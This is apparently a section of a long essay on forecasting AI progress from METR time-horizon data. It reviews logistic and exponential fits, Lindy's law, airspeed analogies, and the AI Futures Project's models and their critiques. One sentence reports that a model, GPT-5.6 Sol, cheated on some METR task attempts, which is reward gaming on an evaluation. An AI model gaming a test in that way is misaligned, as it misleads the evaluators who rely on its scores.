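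Ge and colleagues concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear", but they also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. They aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". A later version for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

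The inflection date is enough to roughly reconstruct the curve's ceiling. Only one logistic curve has its inflection point on that date and passes through METR's original time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes), and its ceiling is 207 minutes. Using GPT-5 (138 minutes) instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a ceiling of 228 minutes. The curve therefore implied that AI models' time horizons would never go much above three and a half to four hours.

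### Why the logistic fitted so well

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between each curve and METR's horizons. The square root of this error gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit was designed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27 | 5 minutes | Horizons in minutes |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | 204 | 14 minutes | Results on individual tasks |
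| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Logarithms of horizons |
| Base × reasoning, spline | 512 | 23 minutes | Results on individual tasks |
| Base × reasoning, exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Results on individual tasks |

(A spline is a flexible curve made of joined pieces. The next part of this section explains the "base × reasoning" models.)

The simple logistic had an advantage because it was the only curve whose constants Ge and colleagues chose to minimise this error. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. A model with exponential base and reasoning terms can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the contribution from reasoning is tiny, so the shape of the curve can't explain why the model's error is eight times as large as METR's.

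Ge and colleagues had too few models to hold any out for testing, so all five errors were also measured on the data used to fit the curves.

Squared error in minutes gives most of the weight to the newest models. A curve that makes GPT-2's two-second horizon 100 times too long is off by 3.3 minutes, which adds 11 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that is only 10% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is off by 17 minutes and adds 299. METR measured a horizon of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. The reconstructed logistic with the higher ceiling gives 48 seconds, and the one with the 207-minute ceiling gives four seconds. The four-second estimate would be a huge error in METR's fit, which used logarithms, but it adds little to the squared error in minutes.

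The fit also left out Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR published a horizon of 289 minutes on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The reconstructed curve gives about 174 minutes for that model's release date. Including the model would have raised the logistic's mean squared error from 27 to about 850, unless Ge and colleagues refitted the curve with a higher ceiling. METR's exponential would probably have been well below 289 minutes too, so this result didn't settle which curve was right.

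### Multiplying base ability by reasoning

The second model in the paper has a reason for progress to slow. It separates what a language model can do without reasoning from what reasoning adds:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

In the main version, base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

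On this account, larger models and more training data drove progress at first. Those gains then slowed because of the cost of scaling, and reasoning became the main source of progress. The forecast is that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough.

Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of k logistic curves with inflection points spaced α apart:

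f(x) = σ(x−α) × σ(x−2α) × ... × σ(x−kα)

Here x is time and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They prove that if α is at least 2, growth is close to exponential before time zero, slows as one component after another passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last one has passed.

This is because the components' percentage growth rates add when the components are multiplied together. Each component's rate starts at 1 and falls towards zero around its inflection point. With two components and α = 4, the combined rate is 1.98 at time 0, 1.00 at time 6 and 0.02 at time 12.

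The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every component levels off and that no new ones are added. Under these assumptions the growth rate can only fall, while METR's data show growth speeding up. The model fitted to the data can speed up, because adding 1 to the reasoning term lets reasoning start with almost no effect and then grow quickly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this acceleration, which is the feature of the fitted model that matters most for recent progress.

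### Comparing the forecast with later models

The table compares METR's results with forecasts from the reconstructed logistic with the 207-minute ceiling and from an exponential that starts at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubles every seven months. Both forecasts are for the date in the second column.

| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.2 hours |
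| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or over 270 | 3.4 hours | 5.9 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 November 2026 | about a work week | 3.4 hours | 9.5 hours |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from a July 2026 article by the technology news site eWeek. When the model cheated on an attempt, the lower figure counts that attempt as a failure and the higher figure counts it as a success. Even the lower figure is about three times the logistic curve's ceiling.

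By November 2026 the logistic forecast was too low by a factor of about 12, assuming a 40-hour work week, and the exponential forecast was too low by a factor of about four. Starting the exponential from o3, as in the previous section, gives 13 hours, which is too low by a factor of three. Forecasts of exponential growth did prove fragile, as Ge and colleagues had argued, but they were too low rather than too high.

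The logistic forecast fails even after adjusting for changes in METR's tests. The tasks that METR introduced in January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the forecast's ceiling by the same percentage puts it between 5.3 and 5.9 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of calculating the 50% horizon would lower it by up to 35% for recent models, which would still leave Opus 4.6 at nearly eight hours. Opus 4.6's confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, so its result alone leaves a little doubt that horizons have passed the ceiling, but a horizon of a work week is too far above the ceiling to leave any.

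The second model is harder to score because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential, with nearly the same error, until about July 2026. The model puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so better reasoning could at most double the horizon after that. Any further growth would have to come from base ability, which was already past its own inflection point. But the horizon rose about three and a half times between METR's lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and its November result. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, though there is no sign of a plateau yet.

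Some people who expected exponential growth to continue also forecast too little progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. She had allowed for the possibility that growth was already faster than the long-run trend. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

These scores apply to METR's tasks. Naam argues that horizons for real work inside AI companies are much shorter and have grown more slowly, but slower growth is not evidence of a ceiling.

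### Alexander's criticism

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the logistic forecast in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He gave it first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and included a chart showing the next model released after the analysis far above the forecast. One model was weak evidence, especially since METR could measure it only roughly, but later releases have supported his conclusion.

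Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must eventually slow, but he argues that this gives no reason to expect the slowdown just when somebody fits a curve. He thinks anyone who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it, for example with a model of how data centres grow and algorithms improve. Without such a model, he would fall back on a rule of thumb about how long trends usually last.

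The paper by Ge and colleagues partly meets this demand, because their second model gives a cause for the slowdown. But it contains no figures for spending, computing power or the rate at which researchers find new methods, and its dates come entirely from curves fitted to the horizons.

Alexander's example of a trend that did level off is the official airspeed record. He suggests that a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for anything faster. The engineer's part is doubtful, because an air-breathing NASA aircraft later flew about three times as fast as the official record. The forecast would have depended mostly on the economist foreseeing that the US Air Force would lose interest.

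*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gave an economic reason for AI progress to slow. It estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but after that they couldn't keep increasing it much faster than the total.

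This slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. The forecast period runs until the end of 2027, and the forecast is for slower growth rather than a ceiling, so it is much easier to reconcile with the data than the simple logistic.

### Counting AI systems and papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, looked at a much longer period. They proposed that AI develops in waves, each following its own logistic, and added the waves together:

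L(t) = a0 + Σ a_i / (1 + e^(−(t−m_i)/w_i))

For each wave, a_i is the ceiling, m_i is the midpoint (the inflection point) and w_i determines how long the wave lasts. The constant a0 is the starting level.

Their main data are a running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fitted three waves to this total, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would fade around 2035–2040 unless there was another theoretical breakthrough. They therefore thought it unlikely that a "technological singularity", in which AI far surpasses people and transforms society, would happen in the foreseeable future.

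The three-wave curve has an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.985 for a single logistic and 0.945 for an exponential. This fit is less impressive than it looks because the data are a running total, which can never fall, and three waves give the curve ten adjustable constants. Jin and colleagues also tested all these curves on the same data they used to fit them.

The ceiling also depends on how the systems are grouped. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. Without a0, these three curves add up to 768 systems in 2023, close to the 771 on the curve for all systems, but their ceilings add up to 1,255 rather than 1,743. Fitting the categories separately therefore halves the predicted growth after 2023.

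Jin and colleagues date the decline by defining the end of a wave as m + 2σ, where m is the wave's midpoint and σ = πw/√3. For AI systems, w is 4.33 years, so the current wave ends 15.7 years after its midpoint, in 2040. By then the wave has reached 97% of its ceiling, and new systems are appearing at a tenth of the peak rate. Any error in m or w would shift the 2040 date, and the data stop before the midpoint.

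As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic curve to the running total of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Its midpoint is late 2024 and its end date is 2036. The check shows that two counts of activity during the same boom produce similar curves. Jin and colleagues call this cross-validation, but it isn't a test on later data.

It is too early to judge the 2035–2040 forecast. Even the claim that new systems appeared fastest around 2024 is hard to test, because a logistic curve grows at nearly the same rate for several years around its midpoint. The curve predicts that the yearly number of new systems will be only about 8% below the peak by late 2026, but about a third below it by 2030, which would be much easier to detect.

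Some of the curves for individual research fields are easier to check. The curve for language research has its midpoint in early 2022 and a ceiling of about 34,400 papers, so it allows only about 14,000 more after 2023. Counts of papers posted since then could already show whether that ceiling was too low.

A peak in 2024 already looks wrong as a forecast of AI ability. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The curves by Jin and colleagues would be weak evidence about future ability even if their counts proved accurate, because the number of systems can level off while each new system improves faster, and the number of papers can keep rising after progress in ability slows.

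Both this study and the paper by Ge and colleagues allow for a new breakthrough. This is sensible, since a new method can start another S-curve. But it makes the forecasts harder to test, because if progress continues, a defender can say a breakthrough occurred. Neither study gives a rule for what counts as a breakthrough or estimates how likely one is.

### Solar power and the date of a plateau

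The second item on Alexander's list is the set of solar power projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report from the International Energy Agency. He uses a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions with what happened. Year after year, the agency projected that growth in installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on stated assumptions about policy, so they aren't pure curve-fitting, but they still gave readers a poor idea of how quickly solar power would spread.

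A forecaster who keeps predicting an immediate plateau will eventually be right. Suppose installations grow for 15 years and then stop, and each year the forecaster says they have just stopped. The first 15 forecasts are early by an average of eight years, and the next is correct. Being right on the 16th try is no evidence of skill in dating the plateau. The earlier misses also don't suggest that installations could grow forever.

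Alexander's third example is the United Nations' birth rate projections. In countries where birth rates were falling, the UN repeatedly predicted a slowdown in the decline too early. The decline has to slow at some point because birth rates can't fall below zero, and Alexander thinks it may already have slowed in South Korea.

The logistic curve fitted to airspeed records in August 1955 was wrong in the same way. Within months, the Fairey Delta 2 flew faster than the curve's predicted ceiling. The official record did more or less stop rising about ten years after the forecast, but at 2.6 times that ceiling.

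## How far ahead can AI trends be extrapolated?

METR's time horizon can be extrapolated about a year ahead. Over that period, a range of plausible doubling times gives similar dates for month-long tasks, mostly in 2027, but the dates for year-long tasks run from late 2027 to 2032. Forecasters can model the causes of AI progress instead of extending a curve, but the central dates from the best-known such model have also moved by years.

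### The aircraft analogy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, have pointed to aircraft speeds and computer processors as cases where scaling ended. In AI, scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Aircraft speeds rose steeply for decades and then stopped rising, so the gains from scaling AI may stop too.

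The processor example is less discouraging than the aircraft one. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept improving chips in other ways, such as adding more cores. A forecaster who tracked only clock speed would have missed those improvements.

Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten article, reads the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, each replacing the previous one once that had reached its limits. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, makes a similar argument about technology in general. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but thinks successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future depend largely on such assumptions about how technology develops, and less on technical facts about AI.

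The airspeed record fits Kurzweil's view until 1965 and Narayanan's view afterwards. Whether AI progress will stop in the same way depends on whether it faces the same obstacles.

### Comparing the obstacles

People already complete month-long tasks, so no law of physics prevents a machine from completing them. But a physically possible milestone can still go unreached. The official airspeed record has not reached 3,000 mph, although the X-15 rocket plane flew much faster.

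Cost is a closer parallel. Each extra mile per hour of aircraft speed required more fuel and more expensive materials, and AI companies have kept up their pace of progress partly by spending far more on computing power each year. Their spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. By Epoch AI's count, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's entire economic output, around the end of 2031. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, revenue growth has to slow before then, and spending growth will probably slow with it. Like the limit on useful airliner range, this limit comes from outside the fitted data, but it is too far above current revenue to predict when a slowdown will start.

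Demand for faster aircraft disappeared because airlines preferred cheaper seats and the US Air Force had other priorities. The revenue figures show no similar loss of interest in better AI so far, but customers could still come to prefer cheaper models over more capable ones.

Companies may also find it harder to improve the abilities that customers want next. They have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Time horizons on well-defined tasks could therefore keep rising while progress on other work slows.

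Regulation came too late to explain why airliners first stopped getting faster, though it later limited Concorde. With AI, governments or companies could intervene while progress is still fast. Some forecasters leave this possibility out of their forecasts. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts what will happen without a substantial deliberate slowdown, and it urges companies to slow down. If they do, the milestones will arrive later than forecast, even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

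### AI that helps to build AI

Unlike a faster aircraft, a better AI model can help researchers build its successor. This already seems to be happening, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common equation for this feedback:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Suppose an AI's capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a positive constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. Growth is slower than exponential if r is between 0 and 1, exponential if r is 1, and hyperbolic if r is above 1, in which case capability becomes infinite on a particular date. With r = 2 and initial growth of 50% a year, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, and capability becomes infinite after two years.

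Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects capability to become infinite on a particular date. The equation must stop working before then, because it gives an infinite value. He also identifies a practical obstacle in what he calls generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one that it helped to create. If each generation takes six months, there can be only two a year, so capability can't become infinite on any date, however large each improvement is. It could still grow faster than an exponential for a while, but Ord thinks this would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

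Self-improvement therefore doesn't rule out a plateau. Ord points out that very fast growth, like exponential growth, may be the early part of an S-curve. But the plateau could be far higher than a forecaster would expect from the earlier trend.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second step could fail if researchers lack the computing power to run more experiments. He argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of this objection, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than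 he did before, but is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

Predictions that growth will run to infinity, such as Stine's 1961 forecast for vehicle speeds, have a poor record. Fisher and Severini cite an older example from the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

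### Lindy's law and the chance that a trend ends

A forecaster who doesn't understand what drives a trend can still estimate how long it will last. Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The usual justification is that the forecaster has come across the trend at a random point in its life. Suppose it has lasted T years so far, and this is a fraction f of its total life, with every value of f between 0 and 1 equally likely. The total life is T/f. The trend ends within the next x years if T/f is less than T + x, which means that f must be greater than T/(T + x). The chance of that is

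P = x / (T + x)

When x equals T, the chance is 50%, so the median remaining life is equal to the time elapsed. (The mean is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.) This is a form of the Pareto distribution, which Alexander assumes. He dates AI's "scaling era" from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. The chance that it would end within two years was therefore

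2 / (7 + 2) = 22%

The rule's result depends heavily on the starting date. One example is applying it to the official airspeed record in May 1965, just after the Lockheed YF-12A flew at 2,070 mph.

| Start of the trend | Years elapsed by 1965 | Median end date | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending by 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903, Wright brothers | 62 | 2027 | 3% | 15% |
| 1945, first jet record | 20 | 1985 | 9% | 35% |
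| 1956, Fairey Delta 2 | 9 | 1974 | 18% | 55% |

The trend ended almost at once, which would have seemed very unlikely to someone who counted from the Wright brothers but quite possible to someone who counted from the Delta 2.

Lindy's law can also be combined with a fitted curve. Extrapolating the exponential fitted in 1965 gives a speed of 3,000 mph in 1971. Lindy's law gives a 91% chance that the trend would last those six years if it began in 1903, but only 60% if it began in 1956. Neither probability is low enough to rule out the milestone, but the second is a much stronger reason to doubt it.

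The later date fits Alexander's wording better. He says that the time until a trend changes shape should be about as long as the time since it last changed, and growth in airspeed changed sharply in 1956. AI progress also changed shape recently, when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If we count from then, the trend was 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years was about 55%. That chance falls to 12.5% if we count from 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests.

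The 55% chance of a change in shape includes both a plateau and a further acceleration. The rule doesn't give a separate probability for each.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its life is also doubtful. People tend to pay attention to a trend when it is spectacular, as airspeed was in 1965, and by then it may be nearer its end than it would be at a random moment. A simpler alternative is to assume a constant one-in-20 chance of stopping each year, as the AI Impacts survey of plateaus suggests. This gives about a 10% chance of stopping within two years, whatever the starting date.

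### From week-long to month-long tasks

In November 2026 the longest time horizon was about a work week, or 40 hours. A work month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log2(167/40) = 2.06

At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach month-long tasks in July 2027, 7.4 months after METR published its update on 20 November 2026.

The doubling time may not stay constant. If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

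D × (d^n − 1) / (d − 1) months

In the table, D is 3.6 months except in the last row. The illustrative values of d are 0.8 in the quickening case and 1.5 in the slowing case. The last row assumes an immediate return to the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow gradually to roughly its earlier rate.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, 50% success | Month-long tasks, 80% success | Year-long tasks, 50% success |
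|---|---|---|---|
| Quickening, each 20% shorter | June 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| Constant, 3.6 months | July 2027 | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| Slowing, each 50% longer | September 2027 | late 2029 | March 2032 |
| Constant, 7 months | February 2028 | June 2029 | March 2030 |

The curves' predicted dates for month-long tasks at 50% success fall within eight months of each other, because only two doublings are needed and the curves have little time to separate. Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) need 5.6 doublings, and their predicted dates span more than four years. The quickening curve also reaches an infinite horizon in May 2028, which is a good reason not to use it beyond the next few doublings.

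For month-long tasks, the required success rate matters as much as the curve. The third column assumes that 80% horizons are one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. This adds 2.3 doublings, or more than eight months at the current rate. If the true starting horizon is 20 hours, the constant case moves 3.6 months later, and if it is 80 hours, 3.6 months earlier. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

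Lindy's law can be used to roughly estimate how likely the current fast trend is to continue at a constant rate. If the trend began at the start of 2024, it has an 82% chance of lasting until models can do month-long tasks and a 63% chance of lasting until they can do year-long ones.

Earlier projections of this kind now look too late. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from o3 would have put month-long tasks in early 2029, about a year and a half later than the constant case now gives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that they also tended to underestimate progress. His own extrapolations of the trend to the end of 2026 were too low. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, whereas the leaders of AI companies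 were slightly too optimistic.

These underestimates are not a reason to expect the next forecast to be too low. Forecasters who extrapolated the airspeed record in 1955 were also too cautious, but ten years later, those who allowed for the faster growth were far too optimistic.

### Modelling the causes of progress

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, tries to avoid this problem by modelling what drives the trend. In December 2025 it published its AI Futures Model, which in outline works as follows.

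1. It projects the computing power and the number of human researchers at the leading AI company.
2. It combines human and AI labour with computing power for experiments to estimate how quickly software improves. Each improvement is harder to find than the last.
3. It multiplies the computing power used for training by the efficiency of the software. The result, called effective compute, can rise because a company buys more chips or because it uses them better.
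4. Effective compute determines how good AI is at coding and at "research taste", which means choosing experiments and learning from them.
5. Better AI does more of the research, which speeds up the software progress in step 2.

The forecasters choose a range of values for each constant, and a computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The spread of results gives a probability for each date.

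This model can represent a slowdown in chip supply and an acceleration from automation at the same time, which a fitted curve cannot. Its main milestones are the Automated Coder, which a company would value more than all its human programmers, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make the company's human researchers unnecessary.

The first version still depended on a fitted curve, because it used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, expected growth in the time horizon to speed up, and with his settings the model gave a median date of 2029. Switching to an exponential and keeping his other settings gave 2034, while an exponential with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030. The choice of curve therefore mattered nearly as much as it would have in a simple extrapolation.

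Forecasters also had to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate when this milestone will arrive, by extrapolating either how much AI speeds up programmers or AI companies' revenue. The group now gives the most weight to the speed-up because the level needed for an Automated Coder is easier to estimate.

### titotal's critique of the earlier model

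The group had used a simpler model for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That model estimated when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model.

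The model gave a probability of 40–45% to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out its formula:

H = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H is the time horizon at 80% success, H0 is its starting value, T0 is the first doubling time, and α is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. With the model's central values of 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 0.1, this becomes

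H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where t is in months. The horizon is 38 hours after two years and about five work years after three. After 45 months it is infinite.

The horizon becomes infinite at time T0/α, regardless of its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The model also included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although it strongly affects the result.

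titotal showed that the data could not justify this curve over others. Two curves with three constants each fitted METR's horizons almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. Six curves with plausible arguments behind them gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

The description of the model's second method included a logistic curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The forecasters set the curve's ceiling by hand at 2.0, above the milestone score of 1.5. If they had set it at 1.4, the curve would never have reached the milestone. But titotal found that the simulation didn't use this curve. It used dates that the forecasters had entered directly.

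titotal also ran the first method backwards. It implied that AI research had become about two-thirds faster since 2022 because of AI, while one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3–30%.

### The forecasters' reply

Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They said the last problem came from a bug, and that fixing it moved the median date nine months later. This fix and other corrections together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

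They defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if AI ever reaches that point, its horizon must at some stage grow faster than an exponential. They also argued that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes apply to many kinds of long tasks, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than extending it from one minute to two.

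They replied that an AI with a much shorter starting horizon should also have a longer first doubling time, so changing only the starting value was misleading. This is reasonable if the doubling time depends on ability, but a forecaster then has to estimate how the two are related.

The argument about infinite horizons supports faster growth eventually, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, and the forecast date depends on that figure. titotal also asked what could make the horizon rise from 1,000 to 10,000 work years in about five weeks, as the curve implied. A company could hardly train a new model in that time. Ord's point about generation time leads to the same objection.

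The forecasters' broader defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on AI progress, and that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone. titotal thought that models without strong theory or evidence behind them shouldn't guide such decisions.

### How the forecasts have fared

The superexponential curve was soon too high. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Another user replied that the curve published with *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year, which would have required almost tenfold growth in under five months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

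The group's forecasts first moved later and then moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's settings) | August 2027 |
| 2025, after corrections | Superhuman coder (Lifland's settings) | November 2029 |
| December 2025, new model | Superhuman coder (Lifland's settings) | December 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
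| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (all the forecasters) | 2027 |

The milestones differ, but the last one is harder to reach than the others, so the final change is larger than the dates suggest.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the change in April mostly to faster growth in METR's horizons. They cut their doubling-time estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

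The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. In December 2025, they had moved their dates later, partly because they expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The causal model therefore underestimated the effect that it was supposed to capture better than a curve.

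The updated model kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. Its median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two dates. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The filtered result is fragile because it depends on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters don't yet know which of the model's assumptions was wrong. It also depends on a single estimate. If Anthropic's overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of the range that METR considers plausible, the speed-up due to AI would be well below 1.7, and there would be much less reason to move the dates.
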